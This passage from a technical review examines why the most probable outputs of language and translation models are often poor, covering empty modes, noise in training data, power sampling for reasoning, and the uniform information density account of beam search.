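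Fixing the output length is enough to make some models' most probable outputs good. Yoshida and colleagues found that a story-writing model's most probable output was often empty, as was their translation model's, but almost all of the story model's most probable outputs of a given length were of high quality. Fixing the length wasn't enough for the LLaMA models, which are more general, because their most probable outputs had several other faults.

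### Good text and the model's entropy

If the best text is neither the most nor the least probable, where does it lie? Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose an answer from information theory, where the information content of a text is its negative log-probability. Surprising text carries a lot of information and predictable text carries little. The average information content of texts drawn at random from a model $q$ is the model's entropy:

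$$H(q) = -\sum_{y} q(y) \log q(y)$$

The expected-information hypothesis is that text seems human when its information content is close to the entropy of natural language. Text with much less information is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow. If a model represents human language well, its own entropy $H(q)$ can stand in for that of natural language, so good output should have a log-probability near $-H(q)$.

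The most probable output of a random process can be very different from its typical outputs. For a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of flips is all heads, but nobody would expect to see it in a long series. For 100 flips, the all-heads sequence has a log-probability of −51.1, while any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has −67.3, which is exactly the negative of the entropy of the 100 flips. All heads is about 11 million times as probable as any one of these mixed sequences, but there are more than $10^{28}$ of them. A search for the most probable sequence would return all heads, even though the coin typically lands tails about 40 times.

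Meister and colleagues tested the hypothesis on stories from a version of GPT-2 and on news summaries from BART. For each input, they estimated the entropy from 100 random outputs. They generated text with several methods, including beam search at widths 5 and 10, and collected human ratings for 200 examples per method and task. For stories, the information content of both human text and the top-rated generated text clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated text tended to have much less information. The pattern remained after they divided information content by length. Text within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings than text outside that range.

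The human text is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a model fitted well to human text should assign it about as much information, on average, as its own random output. The ratings of generated text are stronger evidence, but fewer than 5% of the rated texts were on the improbable side of the range, because most of the generation methods mostly produce probable text. The experiment therefore provides little support for the claim that too much information makes text worse, though Zhang and colleagues found that very improbable continuations were often nonsense.

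An information content close to the entropy also doesn't guarantee good text. Random samples match the entropy on average, by definition, but Zhang and colleagues found that unmodified random sampling gave the lowest-quality text. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) includes a sampling method designed to generate low-quality text with the same perplexity as human text. Meister and colleagues claim only that being human-like is necessary for quality.

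Translation is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Ott and colleagues' English–French beam search output was much more probable than the human translations, but three professional translators judged the two about equally good, preferring the machine's version in 46.4% of comparisons and the human one in 42.0%. For English–German, they preferred the human version 80% of the time. So in at least some translation systems, text can be far more probable than what people write without being worse. In their earlier paper on beam search, Meister and colleagues had considered how evenly information is spread over a text as well as the total amount.

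The hypothesis could explain why a single cutoff fails in selective sampling. Some prompts allow many more continuations than others, so a model's entropy depends on the prompt, and the turning point should shift with that entropy.

### Preference-trained models and recent ratings

Developers now usually train language models further on human preferences, commonly with a reward model that scores their outputs. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied how this changes the relation between probability and quality. They measured quality by the reward model's score and took the probabilities from the language model as it was before preference training.

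In theory, the ideal result of such training is a new distribution $p_+$ that reweights the original distribution $p$ by the reward $r$:

$$p_+(y) \propto p(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A smaller value of the constant $\beta$ gives the reward more weight. Taking logarithms shows that $\log p_+(y)$ equals $\log p(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. In a large sample from the new model, the average of $\log p_+(y)$ is close to minus the new model's entropy, which is a fixed number. The average log-probability under the original model and the average reward therefore have a nearly constant weighted sum, so one can be higher only if the other is lower.

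Tan and colleagues tested this with a preference-trained version of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, generating 2,000 responses under each of 25 sampling settings. Across individual responses, probability and reward rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Across the 25 settings, however, average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.93. Such a reversal between individual cases and group averages is called Simpson's paradox.

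The second correlation is less precise than it looks. Tan and colleagues calculated it from 50,000 collections, but made them by resampling the same 25 sets of responses, one for each setting. Each collection contained 200,000 draws from a set of 2,000, so collections from the same setting would have had almost identical averages, and the correlation is in effect a comparison of 25 settings. The study also has no human ratings, and it scored the responses with the same reward model used in training.

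The positive correlation means that a more probable response was still somewhat more likely to be better, as measured by the reward model. The negative correlation means that settings that pushed the whole output towards probable text, such as low temperatures, gave lower rewards on average. We cannot infer from either correlation how good the single most probable response would be.

Beam search scored lowest in 300 human ratings of open-ended text, which Garcés Arias and colleagues took from an earlier study by their group. On a scale from 1 to 5, beam search averaged 2.00 and human text averaged 3.26. Contrastive search, which penalizes tokens that would make the text repetitive, averaged only 2.30, so avoiding the most probable text was far from enough to match human quality.

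Garcés Arias and colleagues also measured how often people choose words that a model ranks low. Across five open models, about 18% of the tokens in human text fell outside the model's ten most probable, and about 8% fell outside the top fifty. In a separate analysis of GPT-2 models, 42% of the tokens in content words such as nouns and verbs fell outside the top ten, compared with 12% for function words such as "the" and "of". Each low-ranked word lowers a text's score in a search for probable text, but in open-ended writing these words carry much of what the writer has to say.

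## Whether the model or the search for its most probable output is at fault

When a system returns an empty translation, the fault may lie with the model for giving that output too much probability, or with the decision to return the most probable output, called the mode. Most of the researchers discussed so far blamed the model or its training. Eikema and Aziz blame the decision to seek the mode and argue that translation models are better than they appear when judged by their modes. Yoshida and colleagues point to the data, showing that even a perfect model can have a useless mode if its training text contains a small amount of certain kinds of noise.

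Each diagnosis has a different remedy. If the model is at fault, it needs better training. If the fault lies in choosing the most probable output, systems should choose their output another way. If noise is at fault, a system can keep seeking probable output as long as it first rules out the known kinds of bad output.

### Faults in the model and its training

Some errors clearly come from the model. For example, Shi and colleagues' models gave high probability to empty translations, even though their training data contained none.

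Yoshida and colleagues concede a similar case in their own results. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write the last sentence of short stories, and the mode was empty for 28.7% of 1,571 stories. They attribute the empty modes to model error because the stories are much cleaner than typical translation data. They suspect that fine-tuning didn't fully overwrite what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where texts end.

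Critics of the training method also point to exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a human translation. In use, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, so one mistake can lead to a context unlike any in the training data. Eikema and Aziz object that researchers have studied exposure bias only in systems that search for probable text. The search itself makes the output less like the training data, so it may cause part of the mismatch.

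Fixing the model has also helped less than this diagnosis suggests. When Yan and colleagues changed the training data so that the most probable output was almost never empty, beam search output barely improved.

### Random samples as a test of the model

The most probable output is only one of an unlimited number, so its faults may not be typical of the rest of the distribution. Eikema and Aziz therefore judged their models by random samples. If a model has learned its training data well, its samples should match human translations in length, word choice and word order.

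They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions. The German models trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs and the others on far fewer. For each language they set aside 6,000 training pairs as unseen text similar to the training data, and they also used standard test sets.

On the held-out text, the samples' lengths matched those of the human translations reasonably well, while beam search output was usually shorter. In most comparisons of words and word order, the human translations were closest to the training data, followed by the samples and then the beam search output.

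The samples also show how thinly the models spread their probability. The ranges below cover the different translation directions.

| | Held-out text | German test sets | Nepali and Sinhala test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability covered by 1,000 samples | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences whose beam search output is among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

For 86.8% of the Nepali test sentences translated into English, all 1,000 samples were different. Empty translations were rare. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translations have so little probability that the mode is essentially arbitrary. They add that because the mode is the output most likely to match the reference word for word, seeking it would be the right rule if only exact matches counted, but nobody judges translations that way.

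Part of this spread may come from poorly trained models, though, rather than from tasks with many right answers. Nepali sentences presumably don't have far more correct translations than German ones, yet the Nepali samples covered at most about a tenth as much of the probability. The Nepali and Sinhala models had little training data, and their test sets contained a different kind of text.

An arbitrary mode also isn't necessarily a bad one. If a model spread its probability evenly over a million good translations, the mode would be a good translation. For the empty output to be the mode, the model has to give it more probability than any single good translation. A flat distribution makes this easier but doesn't explain where the empty output's probability came from.

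Single random samples were worse than beam search output. On the English–German test set, a random sample scored 20.5 on METEOR, against 34.9 for beam search, the largest gap in the study. But when Eikema and Aziz used the reference translation to pick the best of 30 samples, the chosen sample beat beam search in all six directions, on both held-out and test data. The models therefore do produce good translations, but it is difficult to choose them without a reference. Eikema and Aziz propose minimum Bayes risk decoding to do this.

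### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

Yoshida and colleagues start from an imaginary dataset in which every input has $N$ good outputs, all equally likely. In a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples, one of $M$ bad outputs, also equally likely, replaces the good one. A perfect model of this data gives each good output a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/N$ and each bad output a probability of $\epsilon/M$. The mode is bad when

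$$\frac{\epsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\epsilon}{N}$$

Multiplying both sides by $MN$ gives $\epsilon N > M - \epsilon M$, and therefore

$$\epsilon > \frac{M}{N+M}$$

Suppose there are 10 bad outputs. A very simple sentence might have 20 good translations, and then the mode is good until the noise exceeds 10/30, or one third. The abstract of a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ good versions, and then the mode turns bad once the noise exceeds about $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one abstract in a trillion were bad, the perfect model would have a bad mode, but only about one in a trillion random samples from it would be bad.

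Translation lies between these extremes. If a single bad output, such as the empty string, replaces 1 in 10,000 translations, it becomes the most probable output when a sentence has 10,000 or more equally good translations. Fourteen independent choices between two equally good wordings are enough to produce that many translations, and a long sentence could easily offer fourteen such choices.

Yoshida and colleagues call bad outputs of this kind low-entropy distractors. They are rare overall, but there are so few different ones that each can be more probable than any particular good output. The copies of the source sentence that Ott and colleagues found are an example.

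Noise that takes many different forms has the opposite effect, appearing in random samples but not in the mode. Suppose all good 100-word stories are equally likely and each word has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled. A random sample then contains 10 misspellings on average and has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of containing none. (The paper gives $10^{-100}$, the chance of misspelling every word.) But the mode has no misspellings, because at every position the correct spelling is more likely than any wrong one.

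### Modes of real models

The argument concerns an ideal model, so Yoshida and colleagues also used exact search to find the modes of real models. The probabilities below are geometric means over the inputs.

| Model | Inputs with an empty mode | Probability of the empty output |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 57.7% | falls with source length |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on stories | 28.7% | 4 or 5 in 10,000 |
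| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 2.5 in 1,000,000 |

The story model gives the empty output about four times the probability that LLaMA-7B does, but its mode is empty less than half as often. It only has to write one short sentence, so its best full outputs are much more probable than LLaMA-7B's. Whether the mode is empty depends on both probabilities, as the inequality predicts.

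The kind of prompt matters in the same way. Most prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the prompts with empty modes were generally much more open-ended.

The LLaMA models also had bad modes that weren't empty. LLaMA-7B's mode often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's often repeated part of it. For 46 of 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output", apparently left over from its training data.

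If noise is only hiding good text, then excluding the noise should reveal that text. The fixed-length searches described earlier were meant to do this, and they returned fluent and relevant text. The translation model's unrestricted modes scored 27.7 on BLEURT, a learned metric of meaning, while its modes of exactly 12 tokens scored 47.9. All 30 randomly chosen fixed-length story endings printed in the paper are grammatical and fit their stories.

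The printed translations are less convincing on accuracy. For a sentence meaning "Leave your parents to me", the mode was "Give me your parents." For a 32-token sentence about fixing a pool that had gone green, the most probable 12-token output said that the speakers turned the pool green themselves, though 12 tokens is too few for a fair test of a sentence that long. Empty outputs and copies can't explain these mistakes, so some model error remains after the length is fixed.

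Exact search is too slow for longer outputs. To reach realistic lengths, Yoshida and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate, from a partial output, the chance that the finished output will have a desired property $a$, such as a given length. Beam search then ranks partial outputs by

$$\log P(y_1, \ldots, y_t \mid x) + \log P(a \mid y_1, \ldots, y_t, x)$$

They compared this with an ordinary beam search forced to end the sentence at exactly the target length. With the reference length as the target and a beam width of 5, the classifier-guided search found the more probable translation in 62.5% of cases and the ordinary beam in 26.4%. The guided translations scored 63.9 on BLEURT, against 59.9 for the ordinary beam, with almost identical BLEU. At a given length, better search therefore produced text that was both more probable and better. However, the ordinary beam is a weak baseline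 because it often reaches the target length in mid-sentence.

For LLaMA-7B, Yoshida and colleagues used a reward model to decide which outputs counted as acceptable. Human raters preferred the guided output 55.0% of the time and the ordinary output 30.5% of the time. Yoshida and colleagues admit that, besides removing noise, a reward model steers the search towards good answers, so this result is weaker evidence about the quality of the model's most probable outputs once the bad ones are excluded.

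### Learning from one translation per sentence

Eikema later rejected noise as a full explanation in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, for two reasons. First, models still give high probability to empty outputs after these are filtered from the training data, as Shi and colleagues did. Second, the imaginary dataset, with many good outputs for every input, is far from reality. A real dataset usually has one translation per sentence, and the model must generalise from those to sentences it has never seen.

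To generalize, Eikema argues, a network must treat different contexts as if they were the same. It maps them to similar internal representations, so what it learns in one context also affects its predictions in the others. Sometimes people would continue these contexts in different ways. The model then spreads probability over continuations that don't belong, and these errors accumulate over a sentence. On this view, bad modes may be an unavoidable by-product of generalization.

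Eikema offers no experiment, but the shared end token in Shi and colleagues' study looks like an instance of this process, since what the model learns from the ends of sentences also affects its predictions at the first position. The hypothesis is hard to place among the three diagnoses because it implies that the errors are in the model but are reasonable given the data it had to learn from.

### A task with fewer right answers

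If the number of good outputs matters as much as the inequality suggests, mode-seeking should work on tasks that have few of them. Stahlberg and colleagues tested this by comparing translation with grammatical error correction. They call the degree to which a task allows many correct outputs for one input its intrinsic uncertainty. A German sentence has many good English translations, but a sentence with two mistakes has only a few good corrections.

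They measured intrinsic uncertainty with test sets that have several human references for each input. The edit distance between two references is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Intrinsic uncertainty is then

$$u = \frac{\text{average edit distance between two references}}{\text{average length of the references}}$$

If the references are "the cat sleeps", "the cat is sleeping" and "the cat is asleep", the first is two word edits away from each of the others, and those two are one edit apart, so the average distance is 5/3. Dividing this by the average length of 11/3 words gives $u = 5/11$, or about 0.45. If all the references were identical, $u$ would be zero.

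Translation had a significantly higher $u$ than grammar correction among sentences of similar length, and $u$ rose with sentence length in both tasks. Stahlberg and colleagues then trained the same network design on each task. For translation, quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and dropped sharply at large widths. For grammar correction, quality levelled off at a width of about 10. Beyond that width the beam always found the mode, so for this task the mode is about as good as any output from a narrower beam.

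Grammar correction models also concentrate probability on far fewer outputs than translation models do. In grammar correction, the most probable output has 40% of the probability on average, and the outputs from a beam of width 10 together have more than half for about three quarters of the sentences in one test set. In translation, even 1,000 outputs together reach half for only a tiny fraction of sentences.

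The same pattern appears within each task. The higher a sentence's $u$, the less probability its 100 most probable outputs had in total, with a rank correlation of −0.53 for translation and −0.51 and −0.23 for the two grammar test sets. Greedy search also made more search errors on sentences with a higher $u$, though these correlations were weaker, at about 0.2.

Grammar correction differs from translation in more than its uncertainty. The right output is nearly the same as the input, so the model has little trouble judging the length. An exact copy of the input, which would be a serious error in translation, is nearly correct here, so the noise that ruins translation would do little harm. Riley and Chiang found the same tendency in a cleaner test of the cause, which varied the amount of uncertainty by cutting off parts of the source sentence.

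### Favouring probable answers to reasoning problems

A mathematics problem may have many valid solutions but usually has one right answer, and here researchers have recently had some success by favouring probable text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw from what they call the power distribution, which raises the probability of every complete output to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

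$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary random sampling. Larger values favour probable outputs more strongly, and as $\alpha$ approaches infinity, only the mode remains.

Low-temperature sampling resembles sampling from the power distribution, but it applies the exponent $\alpha$ to each token's probability separately instead of to the probability of the complete output. Suppose that the first token A has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation, while B has a probability of 0.6 split evenly among three continuations. With $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling gives A and B weights of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so B is more likely. The power distribution gives them weights of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so A is more likely. It therefore favours openings that lead to a few highly probable outputs.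 Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a plausible step can lead to a dead end, but it also favours copying the source sentence.

An invented example shows how quality can depend on $\alpha$. A sentence has 20 good translations with a probability of 0.014 each, 7,000 different garbled ones with 0.0001 each, and a copy of the source with 0.02. Sampling from the power distribution then gives:

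| $\alpha$ | Good | Garbled | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 70% | 2% |
| 2 | 89% | 2% | 9% |
| 4 | 83% | under 1% | 17% |
| 10 | 36% | under 1% | 64% |
| 20 | 2% | under 1% | 98% |

At first, raising $\alpha$ removes the garbled outputs, which are numerous but individually improbable. Further increases mostly shift probability from the good translations to the copy. The average log-probability rises throughout, while quality rises and then falls.

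Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, give the general rule. For any measure of quality $f$,

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f(y)] = \text{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(f(y), \log p(y)\big)$$

A small increase in $\alpha$ improves average quality only if, among the outputs the system currently returns, the more probable ones tend to be better. In the example, this is true at $\alpha = 1$ and false at $\alpha = 4$, though the model is the same.

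The power distribution can't be computed directly because that would require a sum over every possible output. Karan and Du approximate it by repeated revision. Their method generates 192 tokens, picks a random position, regenerates everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that strongly favors more probable text. After ten attempts, it adds another 192 tokens and repeats the process. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

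On 500 competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, got 49.6% right with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with low-temperature sampling and 74.8% with power sampling. A version trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers got 78.5%. Low temperature alone produced most of the improvement from sampling, and power sampling added nearly six points. Answers from power sampling averaged 679 tokens, against 600 for ordinary sampling, so they didn't shrink as wide-beam translations do. The best value of $\alpha$ was 4, and Karan and Du note that maximizing likelihood outright isn't necessarily best for reasoning.

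The method may owe some of its success to incomplete search. If a model gave the empty answer as much probability as LLaMA-7B does, a 679-token solution would need an average token probability above 98.7% to be more probable. The revisions start from full-length text, so they would rarely reach an empty answer. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that existing power samplers don't reach their target distribution with a realistic amount of compute. In practice, the samplers keep the most probable candidates and discard the rest, and the value of $\alpha$ makes little difference.

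Talwar and colleagues largely reproduced the gains of one power sampler with a simpler method. They generated several answers in parallel at low temperature and, at regular intervals, replaced the less probable partial answers with copies of the most probable ones. This is close to a beam search that moves in large steps. When they fine-tuned a model to match the power distribution much more faithfully, the gains were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks.

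Karan and Du's method brings back familiar faults on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three small base models. The method scored 2.35 to 3.50 points higher than standard sampling on the same 500 problems, but it showed no consistent gain on AIME, a much harder competition whose problems need longer solutions. One model's score on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 20.0% to 16.7%. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

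Zenn and Geiping draw a distinction that helps explain these mixed results. Across different questions in a dataset, a model's more probable answers were usually more often correct, especially in mathematics, but among several answers to the same question, probability did not reliably indicate which were correct. Questions probably vary in difficulty, and a model can assign high probability to its answers to easy questions without ranking its good answers to a hard question above its bad ones. But a search compares only outputs for the same input. When Zenn and Geiping changed the settings of eight decoding methods to get more probable text, accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

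### Observations that separate the explanations

Several of the best-known findings fit every diagnosis. The most probable output gets worse for longer sentences and more open-ended tasks, but a flawed model, a flat distribution or noisy data would each have that effect. The rarity of empty samples, which Eikema and Aziz take as a sign that the models are sound, is also weak evidence, because a model that wrongly gives the empty output a probability of 1 in 8,000 would rarely produce it too.

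Models whose most probable output is empty, even though their training data contained no empty outputs, are a better test. Noise of that kind can't have caused the problem, so the model must be at fault. Copies of the source sentence suggest the opposite. When Ott and colleagues added copies to the training data, random samples from the resulting models contained about the right share of them, while beam search returned far too many. The models had learned the share of copies correctly, and the excess came from noise in the data combined with the search for probable output.

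The claim that the mode is arbitrary is weaker as a general statement. Beam search output beat the average random sample in every translation direction that Eikema and Aziz tested, grammar correction works well when the system outputs the mode itself, and favouring probable text helps with moderately hard mathematics. Probability evidently carries information about quality, at least up to a point.

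The three diagnoses mostly describe different parts of the same failure. When a task has many good outputs, each has a low probability. Model error or noise gives some bad output a higher probability, and a thorough enough search returns it. Eikema and Aziz agree with Yoshida and colleagues on much of this, but they disagree mainly about the remedy. Ruling out bad outputs works only for faults that someone has already identified, and the LLaMA models had several faults that fixing the length would have missed.

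## What a narrow beam adds to the objective

A narrow beam returns better translations than exact search, although both look for the most probable output. This may be because keeping only a few candidates amounts to pursuing a different goal, one that suits translation better than probability alone, or because a narrow beam is just a weaker search that happens to miss bad outputs. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister and colleagues argue for the first explanation. They looked for an objective that beam search optimizes exactly, then asked whether that objective describes good text.

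### Greedy search as an exact solution

The argument uses surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token given everything before it:

$$u_t(y_t) = -\log P(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

An improbable token has high surprisal. The surprisals in an output add up to its negative log-probability, so the mode is the output with the lowest total. Meister and colleagues add a penalty $R(y)$ with weight $\lambda$ and look for the output that maximizes

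$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda R(y)$$

For greedy search, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{greedy}}(y) = \sum_t \left( u_t(y_t) - \min_v u_t(v) \right)^2$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the chosen token and the most probable one at that step, the same quantity that Cohen and Beck limited in their experiments. In the earlier cat example, "the cat sleeps" uses the most probable token at every step, so its penalty is zero. The empty output has a gap of 2.40, which squares to 5.75. Its log-probability was higher by only 0.13, so "the cat sleeps" ranks first with any $\lambda$ above about 0.022.

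The theorem is that as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the solution becomes the greedy output. Suppose the solution matches greedy search up to some position. At the next position, any token other than the most probable one has a gap above zero, so its penalty grows without limit as $\lambda$ does. The greedy output has zero penalty, so the solution must take the greedy token there too, and the same reasoning applies at every later position.

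For a beam of width $k$, the objective scores a set of $k$ outputs together. Let $Y_t$ be those outputs cut off after $t$ tokens, $B_t$ all the one-token extensions of the previous set, and $u(Y)$ the total surprisal of the outputs in a set:

$$R_{\text{beam}}(Y) = \sum_t \Big( u(Y_t) - \min_{Y' \subseteq B_t,\ |Y'| = k} u(Y') \Big)^2$$

When the penalty has unlimited weight, only the set that beam search keeps incurs no penalty. The system then returns the most probable member of that set.

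Many procedures are optimal for some objective of this kind, so this result doesn't show that beam search's objective is worth optimizing. For example, if we replace the minimum in the greedy penalty with the surprisal of the third-ranked token, the same proof shows that a useless search that always picks the third most probable token is also optimal. The theorem is only interesting if the penalty captures something people want from text, and we need experiments to find out whether it does.

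### The uniform information density hypothesis

Meister and colleagues think the penalty captures a preference that psycholinguists had already proposed. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, speakers who can phrase a message in several ways prefer the phrasing that spreads its information most evenly. Meister and colleagues give the example "How big is the family you cook for?", which could also have "that" after "family". Without "that", the word "you" both marks the start of a relative clause and supplies the clause's first content. Adding "that" divides this information between two words.

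One motivation treats speech as a channel with limited capacity. As *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (2024) explains, sending more information than the channel can carry risks errors, while sending less wastes it, so the best rate is a steady one just within capacity. Another motivation is the listener's effort. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, give the effort of processing $N$ units with surprisals $s_1, \ldots, s_N$ as proportional to

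$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n^{\,k} + cN, \qquad k > 1$$

Here $k$ is an exponent, not a beam width, and $c$ is a constant added for each unit. With $k = 2$, three words with surprisals of 2, 2 and 2 give $12 + 3c$, while three words with surprisals of 1, 1 and 4 give $18 + 3c$, though the total surprisal is 6 in both cases.

Some evidence from people supports this. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) tested it on reading times and judgements of sentence acceptability. The judgements supported it more clearly, with uneven sentences tending to be less acceptable.

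The link to beam search is indirect. A narrow beam keeps low-surprisal tokens, and if every surprisal is low, they can't vary much. Exact search will include one very surprising token if doing so lowers the total surprisal, and the extreme case is ending the sentence immediately.

But the hypothesis compares different ways of saying the same thing. Meister and colleagues argue that a model's probable outputs roughly meet this condition, since they are usually grammatical and relevant to the same source. The empty output and the half-finished translation, which a narrow beam most needs to avoid, don't meet it. Evenness also isn't enough to make text good, since a repetition loop in which every token has a probability of 0.99 is almost perfectly even.

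### Experiments with the penalties

In one German–English example from Meister and colleagues, exact search with no penalty returns the empty string, while exact search with $\lambda = 1$ returns the same translation as a beam of width 5. Across a test set, increasing the weight on the greedy penalty brought the BLEU score of exact search close to that of the best beam. BLEU also rose as the surprisals within each sentence became more even, measured by standard deviation. Meister and colleagues call this relationship strong but give no correlation coefficient.

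Some of this result follows from the theorem, since exact search with a large enough penalty returns the greedy output, and greedy search is usually only slightly worse than the best beam. The correlation between BLEU and the spread of surprisals has a similar weakness, because its points come from different values of $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ replaces empty outputs with greedy ones, which would change both quantities even if neither affected the other.

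Penalties that don't refer to the greedy choice make a better test. Meister and colleagues tried four: the variance of the surprisals, the squared differences between neighbouring surprisals, the largest surprisal, and the sum of squared surprisals. The last is the listener's effort formula with $k = 2$ and no fixed cost per word. All four reduced the damage from wide beams. They also tuned a combination of all the penalties, and the best version used only two, with a weight of 5 on the greedy penalty and 2 on the squared one. These are the BLEU scores on 1,000 English–French sentences:

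| Score used by the beam search | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 36.42 | 36.30 | 32.83 | 14.66 |
| Length normalization | 36.02 | 35.94 | 35.80 | 35.11 |
| Log-probability with combined penalties | 36.69 | 36.65 | 36.48 | 36.35 |

The combined penalties nearly eliminate the decline, but length normalization alone recovers about 20 of the 22 points lost at width 500. The penalties add the last 1.2 points there, and perhaps a few tenths at narrow widths.

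The penalty weights are also large. With a greedy penalty of weight 5, choosing a token half as probable as the top one lowers the log-probability by 0.69 and adds a penalty of 2.40. The rest of the sentence would have to be about 22 times as probable to make up for both. In Shi and colleagues' German–English model, the end token has a log-probability of −9.41 at the first position. If the top token there has a probability of 0.5, the penalty on the empty output is about 380, which effectively rules it out.

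The most direct measures of evenness, the variance of surprisal and the differences in surprisal between neighbouring tokens, worked least well. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because these measures don't also penalize high surprisal. If so, single very improbable tokens may be causing the harm, whether or not the rest of the sentence is even.

The variance penalty should also make the empty output more likely to win, because that output has only one token and therefore zero variance by the published formula. Yet Meister and colleagues report only a slight decline at wide beams with this penalty. Perhaps their calculation also counted the start-of-sentence symbol, whose surprisal they set to zero.

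### Later tests of evenness

In *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation*, Jinnai, Morimura and Honda (2023) introduced lookahead beam search, which ranks each partial output by its log-probability plus the highest log-probability that any continuation could add over the next $d$ tokens. It is ordinary beam search when $d$ is 0 and exact search when $d$ is the maximum output length.

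On 100 English–French sentences, looking ahead by up to three tokens gave higher BLEU scores overall than ordinary beam search, and looking ahead by two did best. But the surprisals were less even, so evenness can't explain the improvement. Jinnai and colleagues suggest that quality depends on a balance between high probability and even surprisal. The gains were small on the full test sets for two language pairs, where one token of lookahead never added more than 0.2 BLEU at beam widths of 5 or more.

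Their exact search results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. On the same 100 sentences, exact search scored 2.2 BLEU, with an average standard deviation of surprisal of only 0.29. Very bad output can therefore have very even surprisal, at least when the measure gives one-token outputs a deviation of zero.

Results for dialogue were more negative. Venkatraman, He and Reitter (2023, *How do decoding algorithms distribute information in dialogue responses?*) used a fine-tuned GPT-2 model to generate replies to 7,500 conversations, with greedy search and several kinds of sampling. Human replies were less even than the model's under every setting, and the settings that produced more even text didn't produce better replies. Among replies with similar average surprisal, people tended to prefer the uneven ones when that average was very low or very high. Some of these groups were small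 (one had 12 replies), and the study didn't include beam search with more than one candidate.

Results on reasoning problems are mixed. Gwak and colleagues sampled five solutions to each problem and picked one by how evenly the model's uncertainty was spread over the steps. On problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40% correct. Picking the solution with the fewest abrupt changes in uncertainty between neighbouring steps raised this to 53%, but picking the one with the most even spread overall lowered it to 33%. In correct solutions, uncertainty tended to start high and fall gradually. The loss from picking the most even overall spread was less consistent in the other two models, and on some tests it reversed.

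Evenness may still matter to human readers, but it has weak support as an explanation of beam search because its effect varies with the task and with how researchers measure it.

### The rank of the end-of-sentence token

A simpler explanation, which doesn't rely on a theory of communication, is that a narrow beam drops low-ranked tokens. It drops the end token at the first step, as in the cat example, and drops the first word of a copied source sentence for the same reason.

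Shaham and Levy ran exact search using only the tokens that nucleus sampling would keep at each step, given a threshold of $p$. If a narrow beam helps because it drops improbable tokens, exact search should be harmless under this restriction.

| Search | English–French (BLEU) | XSum summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Best beam width | 40.8 | 36.6 |
| Exact, $p = 0.6$ | 40.6 | 36.6 |
| Exact, $p = 0.8$ | 39.2 | 35.9 |
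| Exact, $p = 0.9$ | 27.8 | 33.1 |
| $p = 0.9$, at most 5 candidates | 40.8 | 36.5 |

With a strict threshold, exact search does about as well as the best beam, and nothing in the method rewards evenness. The test is less demanding than it looks, because at $p = 0.6$ the search must pick the top token wherever that token has a probability of at least 0.6. This makes it fairly close to greedy search, which scored 40.3 and 35.5.

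In the last two rows, a probability threshold of $p = 0.9$ lets in enough bad candidates to ruin the translations, but limiting the search to the five highest-ranked candidates at each step restores the full score.

The simple account would also explain a result from Kulikov and colleagues. Their training penalty against short output helped wide beams but not narrow ones, and they wrote that the effectiveness of beam search "continues to remain a mystery". At positions where the sentence shouldn't stop, the penalty had lowered the end token's rank even more clearly than its probability. If a narrow beam was already dropping the misplaced end token, lowering its rank further would change nothing.

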